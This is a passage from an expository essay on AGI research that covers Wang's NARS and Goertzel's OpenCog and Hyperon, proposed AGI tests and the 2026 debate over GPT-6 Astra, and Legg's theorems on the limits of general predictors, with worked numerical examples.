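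Most software meets these requirements only in part. When a disk is full, the user has to decide what to delete. An algorithm that takes three seconds usually gives no answer after two seconds and no better answer after seven. Researchers have addressed some of the gaps one at a time, with routines for forgetting, logics that can withdraw a conclusion, and algorithms that give a rough answer if interrupted. Wang objects that each remedy assumes nothing else is in short supply. He regards the shortages as aspects of a single problem and wants to design for all of them at once.

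Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence but rejected the idea as "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that no one would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

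These examples barely weaken Wang's definition. The rat's resources would be limited, like any animal's, and Wang does not rank minds by how little they consume. The powerful computer would still be finite, so it would need intelligence for any problem too large for it. The definition excludes only a machine that has enough knowledge and resources for every task it faces.

Wang's more important reply is that a system with limited resources does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. A reader with unlimited time can find any book by checking every shelf, so a theory of ideal readers would not include catalogs. Real readers with twice as much time would still need catalogs in a library of a million books. If Wang is right, the theory of AIXI leaves out much of what an AGI designer has to invent, such as ways of choosing what to ignore. A formalist can answer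 that the ideal reader still defines success, which is finding the book.

Under Wang's definition, a problem no longer requires intelligence once programmers have an algorithm that solves it on available hardware, because the knowledge and resources for solving it are then sufficient. AI researchers often complain that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works, but Wang thinks it is fair to do so.

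*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, argues that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. A machine might adapt very well to scarcity and still accomplish little. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang judges definitions by four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The Legg–Hutter measure is more exact than Wang's definition. The best argument for his definition is its fruitfulness, because a designer who accepts it knows that the program must be able to forget, answer early and tolerate contradictions. Wang concedes that researchers weigh the four standards differently and that no objective rule settles the matter.

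### What only a running system shows

Goertzel began writing AI programs around 1980, on an Atari 400 with 16 kilobytes of memory. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said that programs that seemed certain to work did not work at all. He concluded that people don't solve problems the way they think they do, and that nobody understood thinking well enough to imitate it.

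Pennachin and Goertzel similarly argued that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete system. They thought that connecting ready-made modules from different schools of AI was unworkable. For Novamente, they started with a common way of representing knowledge and had to reinvent most of their borrowed ideas to fit it.

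Suppose a programmer tests a reasoning module on 20 statements. It can try combining all 190 pairs of them. In a complete system, the same module might share a memory of 10,000 statements with vision and language. That makes about 50 million pairs, and every conclusion adds more. Even if the rules of inference are faultless, the system fails because it has no way to choose which pairs are worth trying, a problem the original test could not have revealed.

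Goertzel proposes "cognitive synergy" as a solution. Wang and Goertzel describe it as the hypothesis that the processes in an AGI system must actively help one another solve problems. For example, a process that estimates relevance could narrow the 50 million pairs to a few hundred, and the pairs that proved useful could improve its later estimates.

In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson apply the argument to learning. Mainstream researchers study lifelong learning, transfer between tasks and learning from a single example separately. Wang and colleagues think this separation makes AGI harder to achieve. They expect these abilities to appear together in a system that has no fixed procedure for a problem. Such a system links many small steps as it works, depending on its history and present situation, and may handle the same problem differently the next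 time.

Running programs also helps researchers check one another's claims. Eric Baum built a learning program called Hayek and tried it on an easier version of the Towers of Hanoi in which any disk may go on any other. Pennachin and Goertzel could reproduce his results only with five disks or fewer.

However, when an integrated system gives bad answers, researchers may not be able to tell why. The fault may lie in its rules, how it chooses what to work on, its data or the whole idea of combining them. Synergy makes the fault harder to find, because the more the parts depend on one another, the less a researcher can learn by testing each one alone.

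### NARS: reasoning without axioms

Wang's NARS, or Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, takes its name from the fact that it treats no statement about the world as an axiom. New evidence can change any of its beliefs. Wang explained how in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013), a paper he first presented in 1993. Every belief has two numbers, a frequency *f* and a confidence *c*:

f = w⁺ / w

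c = w / (w + k)

Here *w* is the total amount of evidence, *w⁺* is the amount that supports the belief, and *k* is a constant, which is 1 in the examples below.

Suppose the system has observed five swans, and four were white. For the belief that swans are white, *w* is 5 and *w⁺* is 4, so the frequency is 0.8 and the confidence is 5/6. It then observes five more swans, all white, followed by a black one:

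| Evidence so far | w⁺ | w | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five swans | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 5/6, or 0.83 |
| Five more, all white | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 10/11, or 0.91 |
| One black swan | 9 | 11 | 0.82 | 11/12, or 0.92 |

The black swan lowers the frequency but raises the confidence, because the system now has more evidence. The higher the confidence, the less each new observation changes the frequency. After one white swan, the frequency is 1 and the confidence is 1/2, and a black swan would halve the frequency. After 99 white swans, the frequency is also 1, but a black swan would lower it only to 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, since that would take infinite evidence.

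NARS can calculate the amount of evidence from the confidence, using w = kc / (1 − c), so it does not need to store the individual swans. It does keep a short record of which inputs each belief came from, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

The two numbers also give a range for the frequency in the near future. If the system has seen only the first five swans, the frequency after one more must lie between 4/6 and 5/6. As evidence accumulates, this range narrows toward a single value. In *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), first presented in 1994, Wang contrasted this with Dempster-Shafer theory, a well-known rival method for combining evidence. If 80% of the evidence keeps supporting a statement, his range narrows toward 0.8, but the degree of belief in Dempster-Shafer theory approaches 1.

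NARS forms new beliefs by combining old ones. Suppose it has two beliefs, that Odette is a swan, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, and that swans are white, with frequency 0.8 and confidence 5/6. Its deduction rule multiplies the two frequencies to get 0.8, the frequency of the conclusion that Odette is white. It then multiplies this by both confidences to get the conclusion's confidence, 0.8 × 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.6, which is lower than that of either premise.

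NARS can also reason from examples to generalizations. If Odette is white and Odette is a swan, both with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, this is evidence that swans are white. NARS counts it as 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of one observed case. It copies the conclusion's frequency, 1, from one premise and sets the confidence to 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) calls this way of setting the frequency drastically different from anything in Bayesian statistics. Wang derived his formulas from assumptions about what counts as evidence, so anyone who rejects those assumptions has no reason to trust the numbers.

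NARS also has to select which beliefs to combine, so it gives every item a priority. Items with a higher priority are more likely to get processing time. In each short cycle, NARS picks a task and a related belief, applies its rules, and stores the conclusions with their own priorities. The memory has a fixed size, so when it is full, new items replace those with the lowest priority. A user can ask a question at any time and receive the best answer so far, and may receive a better one later.

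This control mechanism is also the system's most doubtful part. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022), which is sympathetic to Wang's logic, calls the NARS algorithm "very naive" and says that it struggles to discard useless inferences in time. It suggests using reinforcement learning (learning from reward) to train the system to choose its inferences. The criticism is serious because the theory defines intelligence in terms of scarcity, and the mechanism is meant to allocate scarce resources.

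### Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

Unlike NARS, with its single logic, Goertzel's systems use several methods that share one memory. Novamente came first, followed by the open-source OpenCog in 2008 and later by Hyperon, a redesign of OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes all three as built around a store of knowledge called the Atomspace.

The Atomspace is a network of nodes and links, which Goertzel calls Atoms. One node might stand for Odette and another for white things, and a link between them records that Odette is white. The Atomspace is a "metagraph", so a link can join any number of items, including other links, whereas a link in an ordinary network joins two nodes. The system can record that Anna believes Odette is white by linking Anna to the existing link. The network can also store procedures, so programs that reason, learn or act can all read and change the same material.

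OpenCog handles uncertainty with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Like NARS, PLN gives each statement two numbers, called strength and confidence, but it stays closer to standard probability. Suppose 90% of the birds on a lake are swans and 80% of swans are white. NARS multiplies the two frequencies and gets 0.72 for the statement that birds on the lake are white. PLN also includes an estimate for the birds that are not swans. Suppose swans make up 10% of all animals in the system's data and white animals make up 20%. White swans are then 8% of all animals, and other white animals are 12%. Non-swans make up 90% of animals, so about 13% of them are white. PLN applies this rate to the 10% of the lake's birds that are not swans and gets a strength of 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.13, or about 0.73.

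The extra step needs background figures that a real system may not have. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* finds that when these figures are highly uncertain, the two systems often produce similar values of strength multiplied by confidence. The two builders therefore disagree less in practice than their theories suggest, at least where knowledge is poor.

OpenCog allocates attention using a kind of internal economy. Each Atom has a short-term importance, which determines how much processing time it gets, and a long-term importance, which determines whether it stays in memory. The system adds importance to Atoms that help it achieve a goal, subtracts a regular "rent" from those in use, and spreads some importance to related Atoms. For example, if an Atom has 20 units of short-term importance, loses 2 per cycle, and needs at least 10 to remain in use, it will drop out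 in the sixth cycle unless it proves useful again. All the methods share these values, so an Atom that helps one method becomes easier for the others to find.

Goertzel presented Hyperon in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) as a more scalable version of the same design, with an Atomspace that can be spread over many machines. Hyperon's main novelty is a programming language called MeTTa. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) explains that MeTTa programs are networks of Atoms. A rule such as "if x is a kind of y, and y is a kind of z, then x is a kind of z" sits in the Atomspace next to the facts it applies to, so another program can find the rule and rewrite it. Hyperon can therefore modify itself, but the language doesn't ensure that the changes are improvements.

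According to *OpenCog Hyperon*, the developers considered using an existing database for the Atomspace but decided that their requirements were too unusual and built their own. The builders' theory of integration would predict this, but it meant that a small community spent years on infrastructure before it could test its ideas about intelligence.

The plan has since grown to include language models. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel added a "neural space", which lets MeTTa programs query an external neural network much as they query the Atomspace. A language model could then supply knowledge while PLN reasons, and that reasoning could guide the model's retraining. Goertzel was still developing this work in 2026. In his interview with Shapira, he discusses OmegaClaw, an open-source project from an alliance that includes his company SingularityNET, and gives 2029 as his date for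 AGI.

### What the systems have done

The most relevant experiment on NARS tested whether it could adapt to a change without losing what it had learned. *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) compared four reinforcement learners with OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS for practical use. The programs were tested on the cart-pole task, in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Each program first learned the task with normal controls. The experimenters then reversed the controls, so that the command for left moved the cart right, and let the programs learn again before restoring the original controls.

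All five did much worse when the controls changed. Eberding and colleagues report that only NARS performed about as well in the last phase as in the first. The other programs lost much of their original learning while they learned the reversed task. This supports Wang's claim that his design adapts, although the evidence comes from a single task with two possible actions. Thórisson, a builder himself, also co-edited the proceedings in which the paper appeared.

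Other researchers compared ONA with Q-learning, a standard method from 1989 that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. In simple versions of Space Invaders and Pong, and in a grid world with a robot, the two had almost the same success rate, and ONA's results were more stable. The researchers gave the Q-learner an extra action that does nothing, because ONA does not have to act at every step. This made the comparison more even but also changed the original problems.

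*NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (2022) used five tasks from a public collection: walking along a cliff, driving a taxi, crossing a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 and an 8 × 8 grid, and playing Flappy Bird. The experimenters kept ONA's default settings for random exploration and changed only the number of actions it could try. Neither ONA nor the reinforcement learning program was better on every task. The results suggest that a general reasoning system can learn some behavior that usually calls for a specialized method. But these are small problems, and by 2022 other programs had long been learning Atari games directly from the screen.

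Outside games, *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) combined OpenNARS with other software to reason about visual scenes in real time, which its developers believed to be a first for NARS. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark for translating ordinary language into Narsese, the notation NARS uses. The researchers ran every example through ONA and kept it only if the output matched the known answer. This ensures that the translations work, but it also removes the examples ONA got wrong, so the benchmark measures how well a program translates and provides little evidence of how often ONA reasons correctly.

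The record of Goertzel's systems is harder to assess. In an early demonstration, his team used Novamente's technology to control virtual dogs in the online world Second Life. The dogs learned tricks, such as fetching, from a human teacher. This showed several parts working together, but in an environment far simpler than a real dog's. The papers on Hyperon mainly describe its design and what it should make possible.

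None of these systems has become an AGI. In their 2007 collection, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that an integrative approach like Novamente's had an "excellent chance of making it to the AGI finish line". They also warned that researchers' intuitions about their own projects were unreliable. They acknowledged that no approach in the book had yet been very successful, although several had proved useful in specialized domains.

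*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by the developers of a related system called AERA, describes NARS as elegant in some ways but possibly too complicated. By then Wang's team had implemented the first six levels of his logic. The AERA developers thought a full version might arrive "in the coming months or years", and looked forward to settling their disagreements with Wang by experiment.

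Work on NARS continues. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) proposes changes to how its logic handles goals, and Wang published a second edition of his book on the logic in 2025. But *DriftScript* (2026), which offers an easier programming language for NARS, says that Narsese is so hard to read and write that it limits the system's use by non-specialists. A builder could say that small teams never had the means to test these designs fairly. That may be true, but it is hard to distinguish from the designs failing to scale.

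### Coffee, college and other yardsticks

Formalists complained that builders could not measure their progress, and builders responded by trying to agree on a common measure. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Sam Adams, Itamar Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel, set out a roadmap for the field. They disagreed about how to reach human-level intelligence, so they drew on developmental psychology to map the abilities it would require, and placed seven scenarios across this map as milestones. The scenarios included learning unfamiliar video games, attending a preschool for robots or simulated agents, and understanding stories. Teams with very different designs could attempt the same milestones in different orders.

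Another scenario was the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, recognize an unfamiliar coffee machine, look for cups and work out what to do if something is missing. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that people often attribute the test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Goertzel proposed a robot student that enrolls at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and earns a degree. Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs that people do for pay. Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato preferred intelligence tests designed for humans, since psychologists already use these to measure general ability.

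These tests avoid a problem with the Legg–Hutter measure, which depends on the choice of a universal machine. They are less useful for measuring progress, because a system that is halfway to making coffee in any kitchen may score zero, just like one that has barely started. Goertzel has argued that synergy makes this unavoidable, since a system that lacks one essential part may perform far worse than the finished version. If he is right, poor results from an unfinished system would be weak evidence against its design, which also makes the design very hard to refute.

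A test can overstate or understate ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. A machine that has the ability being tested may still fail because it is unfamiliar with the procedure or cannot perceive the material properly.

In September 2026, just after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or test, and compared the published evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing.

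The strongest evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, in which a program explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of exploration, modeling the environment, setting goals, and planning. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its internal reasoning state between requests. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Astra used fewer actions in this second setup than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed.

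The same model scored far higher when the surrounding software managed its memory differently. This result offers some support for the builders' view of integration, but it does not show that their own architectures would have done as well.

Results on other tests were uneven. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other abilities that researchers had proposed as part of general intelligence.

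The comparison also includes ten varied tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who proposed treating success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Diario TI reports that Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, thought Astra might manage one or two, though this is his estimate rather than a test result. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because the ability is supposed to be general.

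The AGI Society concluded that there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, conceding much of the formalists' complaint. But it insisted that a single system must have the required abilities. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalize and check it, so the Society did not count the discovery as evidence of what Astra could do alone.

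## What Legg's theorems of 2006 prove, and what they leave open

Researchers would depend less on tests if they could prove that a learning program was powerful before they ran it. Solomonoff's ideal predictor gave them some hope of doing so. No computer can run this predictor, but there might have been a program almost as general and almost as simple. Existing programs were far less general. The Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, for example, can learn to predict some complex sequences but not others.

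In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that any very general prediction program must be very complex. He also adapted Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that, beyond a certain level of generality, nobody can prove that a program has reached that level. He concluded that work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

Legg considered infinite sequences of bits that some program can generate. He defined a predictor as a program that reads the bits so far and always finishes with a guess at the next one. It has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if nobody can tell when that point has come. These loose conditions strengthen his negative results, because they allow everything a real computer can do.

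### A failure for every predictor

One simple predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It gets every bit of the sequence 101010… wrong, although most people could easily continue the sequence. Before the first bit there is a tie, so the predictor guesses 0, but the bit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1, but the second bit is 0. The counts are tied again, and the cycle repeats.

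Another predictor guesses 1 first, then always guesses the opposite of the last bit. It gets every bit of 101010… right but every bit of 000000… wrong, though the majority rule gets all of 000000… right.

An obvious remedy is to combine them. A combined predictor could follow whichever rule has made fewer mistakes, and use the majority rule when they are level. It learns both of these sequences with at most one mistake, but it is wrong at every step of 11000111000111…:

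| Step | Mistakes so far (majority, alternation) | Rule it follows | Guess | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | majority | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | alternation | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | majority | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | alternation | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | alternation | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3, 3 | majority | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 4, 3 | alternation | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 5, 4 | alternation | 0 | 1 |

The same construction works against any predictor. A program can run the predictor on the bits so far, output the opposite of its guess, and repeat. The result is a computable sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. The program that generates it consists of the predictor plus a few instructions. If those instructions take *c* bits, the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the predictor *p*. Every predictor is therefore always wrong on some sequence that is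 at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself.

Random guessing does not help much. If the predictor gives probabilities, the program outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the basic argument in Legg's paper to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements. Legg added measures of the complexity of the predictor and the sequence, which made his other theorems possible.

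A formalist might reply that a program can still approximate Solomonoff's predictor, with estimates that improve the longer it runs. Sterkenburg answers that the user has to stop the program to make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor and has a contrary sequence. If no program can make that decision, a computer cannot carry out the method.

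### General predictors must be complex

A complex sequence can be easy to predict. A random string of a million bits followed by 0s forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the random part. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block of bits, however complicated the block. These examples raise the question of whether some short program could learn every sequence up to a very high complexity.

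Legg proved that this is impossible. Suppose a predictor *p* learns every sequence whose complexity is at most *n* bits. It does not learn its own contrary sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than *n*. But that complexity is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c

If the extra instructions take 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 999,900 bits. More computing power does not change this, because the proof sets no limit on time or memory.

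Legg also showed that predictors of nearly this minimum size exist. His construction runs every program of up to *n* bits and follows one whose output matches the data. As with Solomonoff's predictor, some of these programs stop producing output and no general method can identify them. Legg therefore built in *h*, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on producing output forever.

After seeing *k* bits, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until *h* of them have each produced *k* + 1 bits. Among these, it looks for the earliest program on its list whose first *k* bits match the data, and guesses that program's next bit. At first, the *h* programs may include some that will later stop, but when *k* is large enough, only programs that produce output forever are left. The correct program is among them, and every program ahead of it that generates a different sequence eventually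 fails to match the data, after which the predictor makes no mistakes.

Since *h* is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, it takes about *n* bits to write down. For *n* = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus some fixed code, which is close to the minimum. Nearly all of the predictor's complexity comes from *h*, and no program can calculate *h* for every *n*. If one could, adding it to the predictor would give a short predictor for any *n*, which contradicts the lower bound.

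Some individual sequences also require a complex predictor. To construct one, Legg combined all the predictors shorter than *n* bits the way the table combines two rules. On the contrary sequence of this combination, each of those predictors keeps making mistakes forever. The two simple rules do the same on 11000111000111…, where each eventually gets four bits wrong out of every six. Legg's sequence has a complexity only slightly above *n*, but no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn it. A longer predictor succeeds because it contains information it could not have learned by observing the sequence.

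### What nobody can prove

These results suggest that very general predictors will be hard to study, because long, complicated programs are hard to analyze. Legg's final theorem is stronger and concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules exact enough for a machine to check any proof. Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg found that these include statements about what predictors can learn. Many programs can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, but when *n* is large enough, the system cannot prove that any particular one of them can.

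The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the system contains such a proof for some large *n*. Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order, checking each one, until it finds a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It would then print that predictor.

The search program contains the axioms and rules, code for checking proofs, and the number *n*. Only *n* varies, and it takes very little space. In Legg's coding, 1,000 takes about 18 bits and 1,000,000 takes about 30. If everything else takes 900 bits, the search program for *n* = 1,000,000 is about 930 bits long.

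Any predictor it prints must have a complexity of about 930 bits or less, since a program of that length produced it. But a predictor as powerful as the proof describes must have a complexity of nearly 1,000,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. The argument has the same structure as the earlier proof that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, and Legg modeled it on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem.

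The theorem applies to every *n* above some threshold, which depends on the formal system and the universal machine. Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of these, the threshold would be on the order of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, although he did not derive this figure. If the estimate is right, nobody can prove that a predictor learns every sequence that programs of a few hundred bytes can generate.

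Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", which gave a mathematical reason for building and testing systems. He extended the conclusion to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict the consequences of their actions. An environment that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly guessed bit is enough to turn any agent into a predictor.

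The theorem supports the builders less than it may seem to, because experiments cannot establish such general power either. A predictor that will eventually learn a sequence may first make any finite number of mistakes, and one that has been right for a billion steps may be wrong at the next. Running a system shows how well it does on the sequences used in the test. That is often what people want to know, but it is a much weaker claim than the claim of general power that Legg showed cannot be proved.

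Legg also wrote that it is "impossible to find any of these algorithms using mathematics", which goes further than his theorem. He had given the complete design of such an algorithm, apart from the value of *h*. Mathematicians can prove that if a particular number is the correct value of *h*, then the resulting predictor has the required power. For *n* = 1,000, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible values, and at least one of them gives a predictor that works, but mathematicians cannot prove which one. The theorem therefore limits what they can prove about an algorithm's power. It does not prevent them from inventing a good algorithm or from proving that it has more modest abilities.

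### The cost of the hard sequences

Legg also proved in the same paper that one short predictor learns every sequence that a program can generate fast enough. A program is fast enough if, from some point on, it produces the first *n* bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps those that have produced at least *n* + 1 bits and match the data, then uses the first one on its list to predict the next bit.

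The time limit removes the need to know which programs run forever, so the predictor does not need *h*. Any computable function that grows faster than 2ⁿ, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, would also work as the limit. A sequence that requires a complex predictor must therefore take extraordinarily long to generate, and Legg called such sequences practically impossible to compute.

The short predictor is also far too slow to use. After 30 bits, it may need about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ steps to make its next guess, or about five seconds on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. After 60 bits, the same machine would need about 170 billion years.

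Bill Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, replied to Legg that the difficulty "lies entirely" with sequences that take a very large amount of computation to produce. He cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, a number that 2ⁿ exceeds when *n* is greater than 400. Hibbard therefore thought it reasonable to regard Legg's slow predictor as an elegant universal predictor for the physical world, although nobody could actually run it. He wanted a definition of intelligence with a realistic limit on computing resources, as Wang had proposed.

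Hibbard's reply is convincing about the need for complexity, but it does not eliminate the contrary sequences. A fast predictor has a fast contrary sequence, because generating each bit only requires running the predictor once and flipping its output. The sequence 101010… takes almost no computation to generate. Hibbard left open whether some practical predictor could learn everything that the universe can generate. Legg's construction makes this unlikely wherever another process has about as much computing power as the predictor and can generate the predictor's contrary sequence.

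Hibbard studied a situation of this kind, in which a predictor tries to guess an evader's next bit in every round and the evader tries to make the guess wrong. Each can learn from the other's past choices. Hibbard proved that for any computable limit on running time, some predictor eventually guesses every bit correctly against every evader within that limit, and some evader eventually escapes every predictor within it. The winner needs enough extra computing power to simulate all its possible opponents, so Hibbard described the game as an arms race. A player who makes truly random choices still wins half the rounds, but one who uses a program to imitate randomness can lose to an opponent with enough resources.

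He also ran experiments with programs that recorded their opponents' behavior in tables. Winning a round enlarged a program's table, and losing shrank it. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them. More frequent random choices could make the game stable. The programs were very simple, so the experiments give only limited evidence about what more capable learners would do.

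In 2011, Hibbard turned the game into a measure of intelligence. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) argues that his proposal contains two separate ideas. One is to rate an agent by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow. An agent that defeats all opponents needing up to 2ⁿ steps would rank above one that defeats only those needing up to n² steps. The other idea is Hibbard's method of comparing growth rates. The paper treats this method as somewhat arbitrary and surveys alternatives. A measure of this kind accounts for running time, which Legg's theorems about complexity leave out.

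Legg considered several ways to make the problem more realistic. Giving predictors extra powers would make them even less like real programs. Limiting only the predictors would leave all his negative results in place, since the limited ones are still predictors. Limiting only the time or memory available for generating sequences would make the problem trivial, because his slow predictor could learn them all. He thought researchers might have to limit both the predictors and the resources for generating sequences, and ask how quickly a predictor learns, but he expected this to be much harder to analyze.

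### Short training programs and large models

Today's AI systems seem to be both simple and complex. Engineers write a fairly short training program, which adjusts the weights of a very large neural network until it predicts its training data well. Legg did not discuss such systems in his 2006 paper, so applying his theorems to them is an inference.

Suppose the training program is 800,000 bits long and the finished network has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 trillion bits in all. The training program can act as a predictor if it starts with no data and trains on a sequence as the bits arrive. By Legg's theorem, it must fail to learn some sequences whose complexity is much greater than 800,000 bits. This is not a severe restriction, because it may still learn many sequences that are far more complex, just as a predictor that always guesses 0 does.

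The finished network is a different predictor from the program that trains it. The training program, the data and the random choices made during training are enough to reproduce the network exactly, so its complexity is at most roughly the total information in these. Because the data can contribute far more information than the program does, the theorem allows a short training program to produce a much more complex predictor, although it does not guarantee that the added complexity will be useful.

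This weakens one step in Legg's argument. He reasoned that if a powerful predictor is complex, the theory behind it must be complex too. That is true if the designers have to specify the whole predictor themselves, but their theory can be short if most of the complexity comes from data. Legg's conclusion that experiments are important still holds, though for a reason he did not give. Designers cannot use a short theory of training to predict everything the trained network can do, so they have to test it.

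The size of modern networks does not confirm Legg's theorems. A network's complexity may be much lower than its number of weights suggests. For example, a network that learns only by playing a game against itself, with a fixed seed for its random numbers, is at most about as complex as its training code, settings and the rules of the game. Legg's slow predictor is short and has no training data, but can learn any sequence that a program generates at a reasonable speed. Large networks presumably need their weights to make good predictions quickly and from limited evidence, whereas Legg gave his predictors unlimited time and data.

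A trained language model also has contrary sequences. Anyone with a copy of the model could generate one by repeatedly choosing the word to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This failure is unavoidable, but it matters little to people who want the model to predict ordinary text. It would matter more if an opponent could observe the model's predictions and benefit from making them wrong, as in Hibbard's game.

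### What proof can offer once the problem is limited

Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, restated the negative results for specialists in learning theory. They saw "no hope" for a learning algorithm that is computable, implementable and powerful enough to learn any computable data. But they also described strong guarantees that provably hold if one of the learner's hypotheses is true.

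These guarantees help to compare algorithms. One kind of learner takes a weighted average of all its hypotheses' predictions, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Another follows only the most probable hypothesis. Legg and colleagues measured error by a standard distance between the predicted and true probabilities, and considered the expected total over an endless series of predictions. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,000, this total is at most about 7 for the learner that averages, while the bound for the other learner is 21,000. The larger figure is a worst case, and the actual error is often much smaller, but a designer who is able to use averaging has a good reason to do so.

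If none of the hypotheses is true, the guarantees no longer apply and the learner may do very badly. A longer list of hypotheses reduces this risk, but if the list covers every computable possibility, the learner becomes Solomonoff's predictor, which is incomputable.

Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method a computer can run, including deep neural networks, depends on assumptions that suit some data and not others. He discusses an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues chose a network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up much more often than complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues saw a similarity to Solomonoff's preference for short programs and suggested that the theory of Solomonoff induction might help explain why such networks learn so well.

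Sterkenburg doubts that a network's resemblance to Solomonoff's predictor explains much. One can design a universal machine that, within some limit on computation, runs only the learning method in question, so any computable method counts as an approximation to the predictor. He thinks it more useful to identify the network's own preference and ask which kinds of data it suits. Mathematicians can help describe that preference, but finding out whether real data fit it also requires observation.

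## Turning the ideal agent into a running program

Legg's theorems limit what anyone can prove about very general programs, but a definition of perfect intelligence might still help a programmer write a less than perfect program. Hutter made two main attempts at a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl keeps much of AIXI's generality, but no computer could run it at a useful size. MC-AIXI-CTW, which he developed with four colleagues, gives up most of that generality, but it ran on a workstation in 2010.

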